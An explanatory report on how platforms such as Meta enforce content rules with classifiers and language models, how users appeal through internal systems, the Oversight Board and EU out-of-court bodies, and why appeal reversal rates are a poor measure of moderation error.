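# Lessons from platform moderation appeals for AI systems that enforce community norms

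## How platforms enforce rules and hear appeals

Content moderation is deciding which posts and accounts an online platform will keep, restrict or remove under its rules. The big platforms publish long written rulebooks and enforce them mostly with software, because there is too much content for people to review. In the third quarter of 2025, users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content. Meta removed less than 1% of it for breaking the rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At that volume, less than 1% could still be more than a billion removals.

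Some of these decisions are wrong. A user who thinks so can appeal by asking the platform, and in some cases an outside body, to review the decision. Company statistics, published rulings and figures from European dispute bodies document these appeals. They are relevant well beyond social media because they form one of the longest records of norm-enforcing AI. These are automated systems that judge whether content or behaviour breaks a platform's or community's rules, and then act on that judgment. Much of the record concerns Meta, which set up an outside board to review its decisions and regularly publishes figures on its own mistakes.

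### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a woman posts a photo on Instagram of herself and her friends at a Pride march, and in the caption she fondly calls them all by a slur for lesbians. The slur is reclaimed, meaning that members of the group it targets use it themselves, without hostility and often with pride. Meta's rules forbid slurs as attacks but allow this kind of use, so the post should stay up.

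Meta can find the post by scanning it with software or through a report from another user. In some categories, software finds nearly all the posts that Meta removes. Meta took down more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for violent and graphic content in the second quarter of 2025, and it caught 97% of them before they reached users, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia.

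Next, a person or software judges whether the post breaks a rule. Software can decide alone or pass the post to a general reviewer, who can pass it to a specialist. Either handover is called escalation. Software can also shorten the queue for human reviewers. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that in 2025 Meta was using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when the company was sure they broke no rule. That left reviewers more time for posts more likely to break the rules.

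Suppose the software misclassifies the caption as an attack. Meta removes the photo and may record a strike, a violation that counts towards penalties on her account. A user with enough strikes can lose her account. After removing the photo, Meta sends her a notice, which European law calls a statement of reasons. It should tell her what Meta did, which rule and facts it relied on, and how she can contest the decision.

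She can then appeal within the app, and Meta reviews the post again. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that many users believe Meta's AI systems make it hard to get a person to review an appeal. If Meta stands by the removal, she gets a reference number for taking the case to the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions. If she lives in the European Union, she can also turn to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that reviews platform decisions but cannot force the platform to comply.

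Five users appealed to the Oversight Board after Meta removed their Facebook and Instagram posts, which contained slurs in a self-referential or positive context. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists the result as a summary decision, the form the Board uses when Meta reverses itself after the Board has picked a case. Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before they can go to the Board, so any internal review of these posts had missed the mistake. The Board's interest in the case led Meta to correct it.

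### The enforcers and their errors

Platforms first automated moderation with spam filters and lists of banned words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, dates the wider use of AI to 2017, when Facebook described its "fairly recent" use of it against violent extremist content. A year later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic sent many human moderators home, and platforms relied much more on automation. EFF warned at the time that emergency measures tend to remain after the emergency ends, and platforms did keep these measures after the pandemic.

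Three kinds of automated enforcer are now in use, often side by side.

A matching bank is a store of content that someone has already judged to break the rules. The software reduces each new upload to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, compares it with the fingerprints in the store, and removes the upload if it finds a match. This is fast and takes little computing power. It works well for images of child sexual abuse, because no context makes a copy acceptable, but less well for extremist videos, because a news programme and a propagandist may post the same clip.

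A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from many examples that people labelled as violating or harmless. It gives each new post a score, such as 0.93. The platform sets two thresholds, automatically removing posts that score above the higher one, sending those between the two to a reviewer, and leaving the rest alone. The classifier is never given the text of the rule, so when the rule changes, the platform usually has to collect new labels and retrain it. Classifiers also tend to perform poorly on satire and on language that changes quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* contrasts this weakness with what Meta expects of its newer systems.

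Those newer systems are large language models, which take the written policy and the post and produce a verdict and, if asked, an explanation. In principle, the platform can change a rule by editing the policy text. In practice, the models differ less from classifiers than this suggests, because Meta also trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way can learn the reviewers' habits, including bad ones, along with the rule.

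All three can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content that did not break the rules, such as the Pride photo. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that the platform left up. The Board recently overturned Meta's decision to leave up one example, a digitally created image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. For a given system, reducing one type of error increases the other. Raising the classifier's threshold for removal means that fewer innocent posts are taken down but more violations stay up. Meta made this kind of trade-off in January 2025, when it cut back automated scanning for lesser violations because, its global affairs chief Joel Kaplan said, the practice had "resulted in too many mistakes".

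Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a figure that sounds much better: less than 0.1% of all content on the two services was wrongly removed in a quarter. The two claims are compatible. If a platform removes just under 1% of all content and 9% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed a little under 0.1% of all content. But someone whose post has just been removed needs the precision figure, and with hundreds of billions of pieces of content, less than 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

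Missed violations are harder to count because the system did not find them. Meta estimates their prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating material, by labelling a sample. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But the estimate depends on who labels the sample. On Instagram, prevalence in the same category had earlier appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to labelling differences caused by changes in how it trained reviewers and ran their work. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models do the enforcing and the measuring, a mistake they share could be missing from the statistics.

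### Who produces the evidence

Company transparency reports like these give aggregate figures for everything a platform does, which no outside body can, but the company picks the measures and labels the samples. The reports are useful for spotting sudden changes. Meta disclosed, for instance, that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. But the reports do little to explain why a platform removed any particular post.

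The Oversight Board, by contrast, hears very few cases and explains each decision. It announced its first cases in December 2020, and the Board's *How we do our work* describes the procedure. Users can bring a case once they have exhausted Meta's appeals, and Meta can refer cases it considers significant and difficult. Since April 2021 users have also been able to ask the Board to take down somebody else's post. A panel considers each case with the help of outside experts and public comments, then drafts a decision that a majority of all Board members must approve. The Board judges whether Meta's decision fitted its policies, values and human rights commitments, so it can criticise a rule as well as the way Meta applied it.

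Its powers are uneven. A ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, and this holds for all three kinds of ruling:

- standard decisions, which review a case in depth;
- summary decisions, like the one on the slurs;
- expedited decisions, for urgent cases with real-world consequences.

The Board's recommendations about rules and enforcement do not bind Meta, which has promised only to consider them and respond publicly. The same is true of the Board's policy advisory opinions, which Meta requests when it wants guidance on a broader question. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. That figure does not separate the recommendations Meta agreed to implement from those it agreed only to explore.

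In its first decisions, in January 2021, the Oversight Board recommended that users be able to appeal content decisions made by AI to a human reviewer. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) listed this among the suggestions for major operational change that would take more than 30 days to analyse, and the question is still open nearly six years later.

The weight the Board's findings deserve depends on how independent it is. Meta chose the co-chairs and worked with them to choose the first 16 members, with the Board taking over selection later. Meta also funds the Board through a trust, to which it added $150 million in 2022. Even so, the Board overturned Meta in four of its first five decisions. A more practical limit is its remit, which did not cover the treatment of whole accounts until Meta invited it to take the pilot case described in the Oversight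 Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. For years, outsiders could therefore learn very little about bans from the Board's record.

The third source is European law. The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, turned several things that platforms had done voluntarily, or not at all, into duties. Three of its articles matter most for appeals:

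- Article 17 obliges a platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons when it restricts content or an account.
- Article 20 obliges online platforms to run a free internal complaints system, and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone.
- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

The Act also requires transparency reports. Meta (2025), for example, reported on Facebook for January to June 2025 under Articles 15, 24 and 42.

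Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, needs to see a removed post to judge the removal. Often only the platform has the post, so it can easily deprive the review of evidence. When a platform does not supply the content in an eligible case, the Centre makes a default decision, a procedural ruling for the user that does not settle whether the platform's original judgment was right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, records many default decisions. The share of cases in which platforms supply the content has stopped rising, and in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts they supply none.

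### Meta's move to language models

Most of this record comes from systems that used classifiers, matching banks and human reviewers. Meta is now replacing much of that setup. On 19 March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would move its apps to more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta had already written in May 2025 that such models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

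Meta (2026) supported the announcement with early test results. Each day, the systems found and stopped 5,000 attempts to scam people out of their login details that no existing review team had caught. They cut user reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They also caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. One system spotted a fake sporting goods shop and, after wider testing, reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Another stopped an account takeover by connecting a new login location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own.

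These results are impressive, but they concern a kind of problem where hardly anyone disagrees once the facts are known, such as whether a fake login page is a scam. None of the published examples deals with slurs, satire or footage of violence. Appeals are difficult in these contested cases because informed people can have all the facts and still disagree about the context or the meaning of the rule. Meta also did not give the error rate before the 60% reduction.

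Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. Its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. If Meta is right, this is a big gain for people whose languages platforms have served badly. But the 98% figure includes any language the systems can process, regardless of how many mistakes they make in it. A model that covers both English and Amharic could still make many more mistakes in Amharic.

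*Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says Meta will move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently beaten the existing systems in all its tests. The company also compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the high-risk decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement. The wording in Meta's announcement is slightly weaker, saying only that people will "play a key role" in such decisions. Meta doesn't promise in either document that a person will hear an appeal over a single post, so the woman with the Pride photo could go through the whole internal process without a person hearing her appeal.

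By June the change was moving faster than "the next few years" suggests. The Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder both relayed the story, which included a broader test result that on average the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. That improvement is real but much smaller than the showcase figures. If reviewers got 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. Some employees told the newspaper that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate oversight and measures of performance for such a quick rollout. Meta rejected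 the criticism and disputed that the point was to save money, though the reported savings run to billions of dollars a year.

### The Board's response

Although the Oversight Board has spent years criticising automated mistakes, it responded warmly to the March announcement within about a week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potential for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also welcomed the prospect of sparing human reviewers some of the most disturbing material.

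They wrote that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that Meta would have to guard against bias, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and systems that cannot keep pace with a fast-moving crisis. They were uneasy about language models in effect deciding what people may say, without human rights necessarily being central to the design. They asked for regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight during the transition, and published test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Meta's own evidence does not show this, since it so far consists of favourable averages and a few success stories.

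On 1 October 2026 the Board opened an inquiry to produce guidance for the whole industry. In the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) it asked for public comments on six matters:

- how enforcement by language models compares with classifiers and human reviewers;
- how to design such systems, including which cases to route to a person;
- how to let a model use context without letting in bias and invented facts;
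- how well the models do in low-resource languages and on images, video and audio;
- what to tell users, and how appeals and reviews should work;
- how to test and audit the systems.

Comments arrived in October. CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, raised concerns about how context is interpreted and about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with a large reach that repeatedly spread hateful content. As of early December 2026, the Board had not published its report. The report will draw on early access to Meta's new system, so it should be better informed than anything outsiders have written so far. Because that access is confidential, readers may have to take some of the findings on trust.

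### Why appeals are worth studying

Most automated moderation decisions are never reviewed. When software removes a post and the author doesn't object or never notices, nobody learns whether the removal was right. Internal audits recheck a sample of decisions, but the public usually sees only an average. An appeal is one of the few occasions when someone reviews an automated decision and records the result, sometimes with an explanation from the person who wrote the post. A reversal gives designers of norm-enforcing AI a specific input, a specific output and a reason to think the output was wrong.

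According to heise online, Meta has already trained its moderation models partly on decisions human reviewers made in appeals. Who hears appeals can therefore affect later models as well as users. If models come to decide most appeals too, there will be fewer new human decisions to check them against, and later models may be trained on the decisions of earlier ones.

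## What appeal reversal rates show about error

The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that overturn the original decision. Published rates run from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the platform and the kind of decision. These rates cover only decisions that somebody contested, which are a small and untypical part of what platforms do. They therefore don't measure a platform's overall error rate, and a high reversal rate can be consistent with Meta's claim that about 91% of its Facebook removals are correct.

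### The main figures

The largest count comes from the European Union. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The total covers accounts as well as posts.

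Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 23.8 million unpaid posts in the EU between January and June 2025. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 posts, or 35% of the number of complaints. So users contested roughly one removal in ten, and Facebook reversed about 3.3% of removals. These ratios are approximate because some complaints concerned posts removed in an earlier period.

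Platforms used to choose their own formats for transparency reports, which made comparison difficult. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) imposed common templates, and the largest platforms published their first reports using them in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the complaint tables in these reports and found that platforms had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million resolved complaints, or 39.1%. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Facebook and Instagram between 30% and 40%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%. Online shops had much higher rates, with Amazon at 67.1% and SHEIN at 93.5%. The 39.1% excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes.

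The same filings contain the platforms' own estimates of how well their automated moderation works. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these estimates for eight social platforms. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, Instagram 97%, Facebook 96%, and YouTube 86% for users' content. Meta's figures here are higher than the 91% and 92% it publishes for Facebook and Instagram worldwide, but the European template covers only automated moderation, whereas the worldwide figures also include mistakes by human reviewers.

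| Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | 165 million internal appeals in the EU over two years | 30% reversed |
| Maynard | 45.3 million internal complaints decided in the EU, July to December 2025 | 39.1% reversed |
| Meta | 2.25 million complaints about posts removed from Facebook in the EU, January to June 2025 | 35% restored |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 disputes in which it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% overturned |
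| Meta | Removals worldwide, end of the first half of 2026 | 91% (Facebook) and 92% (Instagram) correct |
| Trujillo and colleagues | TikTok's automated moderation in the EU, July to December 2025 | 97.6% correct |

### Appeals Centre Europe and its default decisions

The 59% in the table comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a body outside the platforms that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Users can submit disputes for free. Staff first check that the dispute is within the centre's scope, which excludes issues such as copyright and hacked accounts. They then ask the platform for the content and judge whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. A decision takes 65 days on average.

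In the year to March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and decided 10,285. In the cases it could review, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of the decisions to leave content up, and 35% of the account suspensions, though the suspension figure comes from fewer than 150 cases.

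The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, were default decisions, which the Centre can make when a platform has not supplied the content within 30 days. Most concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, or send only the user's short profile biography, which is of little use. Sometimes they argue that a ban for repeated violations falls outside Article 21.

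Nobody outside the platform judged the content in the defaults, the cases where the platform sent nothing, so it would be a mistake to count them as overturned decisions and report a rate of 88%. The true share of bad decisions would be 17% if the platform had been right in all of those cases and 88% if it had been wrong in all of them.

Default decisions are easily confused with decisions on reviewed cases. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* relayed an earlier figure that more than three-quarters of the Centre's decisions had overturned the platform, but that total included defaults. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and wondered whether stronger cases reach this stage or whether platforms are too lenient with themselves in internal review.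 Missing content is a more obvious possible explanation, since the 85.5% figure is close to the Centre's 88% and does not separate defaults from reviewed cases.

### Why precision and reversal rates differ

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". The precision figures in the same filings are closer, at least in principle, because precision covers removals that nobody contested. Both measures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another:

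- Precision is the probability that a post broke the rules, given that the platform removed it.
- The reversal rate for removals is the probability that the platform restores a post, given that it removed the post and the user appealed.

The reversal rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate across all removals, because people who broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts at 91% precision, so 90,000 removals are wrong. If 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 3% of the others do, the platform receives 18,000 appeals against wrongful removals and 27,300 against correct ones. A perfect reviewer grants the 18,000 and rejects the rest, which gives a reversal rate of just under 40%, although only 9% of all removals were wrong. The other 72,000 wrongful removals, four in five, stand because nobody appealed them.

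In general, let P be precision, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and b the same share for rightly removed posts. With a perfect reviewer, the reversal rate R is

R = (1 − P)a / [(1 − P)a + Pb]

If a and b are equal, they cancel out and R equals the error rate, 1 − P, which is 9% here. A reversal rate can be read directly as an error rate only in this case, which requires innocent users to be no more likely to appeal than guilty ones.

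A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the platform makes its appeal button more prominent, and the share of rule-breakers who appeal doubles from 3% to 6% while everyone else behaves as before. The reversal rate drops from 40% to 25%, although the platform makes just as many mistakes. Now suppose the button stays the same and the platform makes half as many wrongful removals. The rate again drops from 40% to 25%. Someone who sees only the reversal rate cannot tell whether the platform made fewer mistakes or more rule-breakers appealed.

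Facebook's European data are consistent with this. Suppose 91% of its 23.8 million removals there were correct, the same precision Meta measured worldwide a year later. Then about 2.1 million were wrong. Facebook restored 786,034 posts, so even if every restoration corrected a real mistake, more than three in five mistakes were left uncorrected.

### Comparing platforms

Reversal rates can even put platforms in the wrong order. Among the big social platforms, YouTube and Snapchat reversed their decisions in the smallest shares of complaints. They also reported the lowest precision of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, at 86% and 94% respectively. TikTok reported higher precision than either but reversed its decisions in almost half of complaints. If the precision figures are right, treating reversal rates as error rates would rank these three platforms exactly backwards.

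Possible explanations for YouTube's low reversal rate include its reviewers rejecting good appeals and its users sending in an unusual number of hopeless ones. YouTube evidently believes the second, since it issued 1.52 million of the about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" that Maynard counted across all the platforms.

TikTok's numbers are odd in a different way, because they imply that it corrected more mistakes than it made. It reported imposing 258.7 million restrictions under its own rules and on its own initiative in the half-year. If 2.4% of them were wrong, as its precision implies, TikTok made about 6.2 million mistakes. But it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times.

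The counts cover slightly different decisions, because the precision figure is only for automated moderation and some complaints come from people who want a post taken down. Even so, one explanation is that TikTok calculates precision from appeals and treats a removal as correct unless somebody gets it reversed.

TikTok has used appeals to measure the accuracy of its automated moderation. Its *DSA Transparency report September 2023* (2023) defined the error rate as the share of videos and ads that TikTok reinstated after an appeal, which gave 6% error and 94% accuracy. The next report, *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, defined accuracy as the share of decisions that TikTok "upheld or maintained", over a broader range of automated actions, and the figure rose to 98.6%. Under a definition like that, a wrongful removal that nobody appeals appears to count as accurate. The imaginary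 platform with 91% precision would score 98.2%, because it reversed only 18,000 of its million removals.

The harmonised templates have not solved this kind of problem. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports against the EU's public database, where platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each restriction. They found that for restrictions YouTube imposed on users' content under its own rules, the database had 170,000 entries and YouTube's report had almost 30 million. For the same kind of restriction on TikTok, the database had 169.2 million and the report had 258.7 million.

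The accuracy column is even less useful. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches. Both figures can be true because accuracy also counts the posts a system correctly leaves up. Nearly all posts follow the rules, so a system that removed nothing would also score close to 100%.

### What else moves the rate

Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do not tell users clearly about out-of-court dispute bodies, although the law requires them to. A network of these bodies asked TikTok in July 2025 to improve its notices. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer a follow-up in December. In the second half of 2025, out-of-court bodies received a total of 14,989 disputes about the largest platforms, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. People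 who file these disputes are probably better informed and more persistent than the average user, and may have better cases. Groups of users also differ in how readily they appeal, so a low number of appeals from one group does not mean that the platform treats it well.

Even within one service, how likely users are to appeal varies a lot by rule. The following shares come from the removal and complaint counts Meta published for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

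| Rule | Posts removed | Complaints as a share of removals | Restorations as a share of complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 13.7% | 55% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.61 million | 13.3% | 39% |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 3.6% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 23.0% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21.4% | 12% |

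Hardly anyone contests a cybersecurity removal, but those who do nearly always win. This may be because a second check can usually settle whether a link is malicious. With a slur, the second reviewer may have no more context than the first. So the 12% reversal rate for hateful conduct could mean that Facebook makes few mistakes under that rule, or that its reviewers make the same mistake twice. The table doesn't show which.

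A reasonable-looking reversal rate can also conceal reviewers' errors. In the worked example, a reviewer who spots 80% of wrongful removals and mistakenly restores 10% of the posts that did break a rule would reverse 14,400 decisions rightly and 2,730 wrongly. The reversal rate would be 38%, almost the same as the perfect reviewer's, but 3,600 people with a good case would lose their appeal.

A poor appeals procedure may keep users from making their case, so that more mistakes go uncorrected and the reversal rate falls. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reported that the European Commission had provisionally found Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions in breach of the Digital Services Act.

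A platform may also reverse a decision because its rules have changed. In late 2025 Meta announced that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not still enforcing policies that no longer exist. Restoring an account for that reason does not correct a moderator's mistake, because the original moderator applied the rule in force at the time. A platform's reversal rate can therefore rise for a while after it loosens a rule, even if the quality of its moderation has not changed.

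The way cases are selected can also skew a reversal rate. More than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from three campaign groups that look for hateful posts platforms have left up, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of them. Without these disputes, its overall rate would be roughly 54% instead of 59%. Campaigners have an incentive to submit clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence of how platforms handle a typical report. The Oversight Board's rate of overturning Meta has the same limitation because it depends heavily on which few cases the Board picks.

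The reversal rate also depends on which appeals are counted. *Appeals by Reporters*, from WordPress.com's parent company Automattic, covers appeals by people who had reported content and disagreed with the result. Automattic approved one appeal, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest a decision on an earlier report. Its reversal rate was 11% of the appeals it decided, or less than 1% of the appeals it received.

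### Better estimates of error

The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which people re-judge a random sample of all removals, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to appeal. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind. Reviewers label a sample of the content that Meta acted on, and Meta publishes the share that broke the rules, with a 95% confidence range. Two people may label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

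The sample need not be huge. If true precision is 91%, a random sample of 1,000 removals gives an estimate within about 1.8 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 narrows that to about 0.6. But this estimate covers only the platform as a whole. Measuring precision for jokes in Maltese, or for slurs in posts by gay users, requires a large enough sample of those particular removals.

The auditor must also weight each rule's results by its number of removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company estimates its total wrongful removals. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each rule, uses it with the number of removals to estimate how many were wrongful, and adds up the results. Applying the overall precision to every rule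 would give the wrong count for violence and incitement, because the overall figure mostly reflects spam.

Labelling errors are a bigger problem than sample size. If labellers get 5% of items wrong in both directions, a platform with a true precision of 91% will appear to have 87%. That error is much larger than the sampling error in a good audit. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes but says these typically do not affect the measurement.

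Meta's labellers also apply Meta's reading of its rules, so in contested cases an audit like this measures how consistently the company applies that reading. If the company misunderstands how a community uses a word, its auditors may well misunderstand it too. Using outside labellers who know the community and publishing how often the labellers disagree would both help.

An audit also requires the platform to keep removed content long enough for someone to check it. An audit of removals cannot find missed violations. Finding those requires a separate sample, such as the one behind Meta's prevalence figures. Audits matter more as automation spreads. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

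Another approach is to correct the appeal data. Each decided appeal is weighted by one divided by the probability that someone in that position appeals, so it also represents similar cases that nobody contested. In the worked example, one in five wrongly removed users appealed, so each successful appeal counts as five removals, which recovers the total of 90,000 wrongful removals. Each failed appeal counts as about 33, which recovers the 910,000 correct ones. The estimated precision is then 91%, which matches the true value.

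The weights depend on how often wrongly and rightly treated users appeal, which a platform cannot observe without first knowing which removals were wrong. If it knows only that 4.5% of all users appealed, every appeal gets the same weight, and the estimated error rate stays at 40%. The platform can do better by estimating each user's probability of appealing from things it knows, such as the rule, the language and the age of the account. That works only if, among users who are alike in those respects, wrongly treated users are no more likely to appeal than rightly treated ones, which is hard to believe. It also fails for users who never appeal, because weighting can only adjust the cases that were appealed.

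The figures from Appeals Centre Europe allow a rough version of this. About 5,000 of its default decisions concerned suspended accounts. When the Centre does see the content, it sides with platforms more often in these disputes than in any other type. If the default cases of each type resembled the reviewed ones, the platforms would have been wrong in about 47% of all the disputes the Centre decided, compared with 59% of those it reviewed. But this assumption is shaky, because the cases in which a platform cannot or will not produce the content may be the ones it handled worst.

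A platform could combine the two methods. A random audit of 10,000 removals would find about 900 wrongful ones, and the platform could check how many of those 900 were appealed and how many of the other 9,100 were. It could then use the appeal rates of the two groups to weight each month's appeals, and repeat the audit whenever it changed the appeal process or the rules.

### What a reversal rate is good for

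Reversals set a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, provided reviewers rarely restore posts that broke the rules. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million. If those reinstatements were justified, at least 4.8% of the removals were wrong. The true share is unlikely to be much lower and could be much higher.

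A sudden change in how often users appeal, or how often they succeed, can show that an enforcement system has broken. Meta monitors both rates after it launches an automated tool, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. This doesn't require an estimate of the true error rate. If the population of appellants is fairly stable, a jump probably means something has broken. Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. It rightly warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate was above 4.1% in all 24 EU languages, with a minimum of 5.9% in Slovenian, so the combined figure must include a great many other actions that Meta seldom reverses.

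Reversals can also suggest whether a platform removes too much or too little under a particular rule. Under the rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed and none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. Under the misinformation rules, it overturned none of 12 removals but 96 of 310 decisions to leave content up. These samples are small and self-selected, but a contrast this sharp still gives an auditor a good idea of where to look first.

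A large gap between the reversal rates of internal and external reviewers is worth investigating. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took down posts after about 10% of complaints from EU users whose reports it had rejected. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions to leave content up that it reviewed, though most of those disputes came later. The Centre may get the strongest cases, or Facebook's reviewers may be too reluctant to admit mistakes. Having the Centre review a random sample of the complaints Facebook rejected would help settle the question.

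## Judging contested cases by a community's own norms

An audit can count mistakes only if there is a right answer to check each decision against. A contested case may have no right answer, or the answer may depend on the community where the post appeared.

### Four sources of contest

Sometimes people disagree about the facts. Suppose a forum bans a member, and a week later a new account appears with the same opinions and spelling mistakes. Login records may well settle whether the banned member is behind it.

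In other cases people would agree if they had the context. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of r/RoastMe, a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic-based communities) that encourages satirical insults about people's appearance. These insults would break the civility rules of most other subreddits. A more accurate system can get such cases right if it receives the context and uses it, but models often fail to use it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on 2,166 cases built from platforms' published policies. The models could find some of the relevant evidence, but they were poor at judging whether it was sufficient and at changing their decision when they were given the missing context.

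A rule can also be unclear. The subreddit r/santamonica forbids "low-effort posts", and two moderators who know all the facts about a one-line question on parking can still disagree about whether it is low-effort. A more accurate system can't help until someone with the authority decides what the rule covers. It can then apply that decision more reliably.

Finally, people may agree on what a rule means but think the rule is bad. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects and added other rules. According to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026), the added rules shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English. More accurate enforcement would not settle a disagreement about whether the rules are good, and it would shut out more of the people who object.

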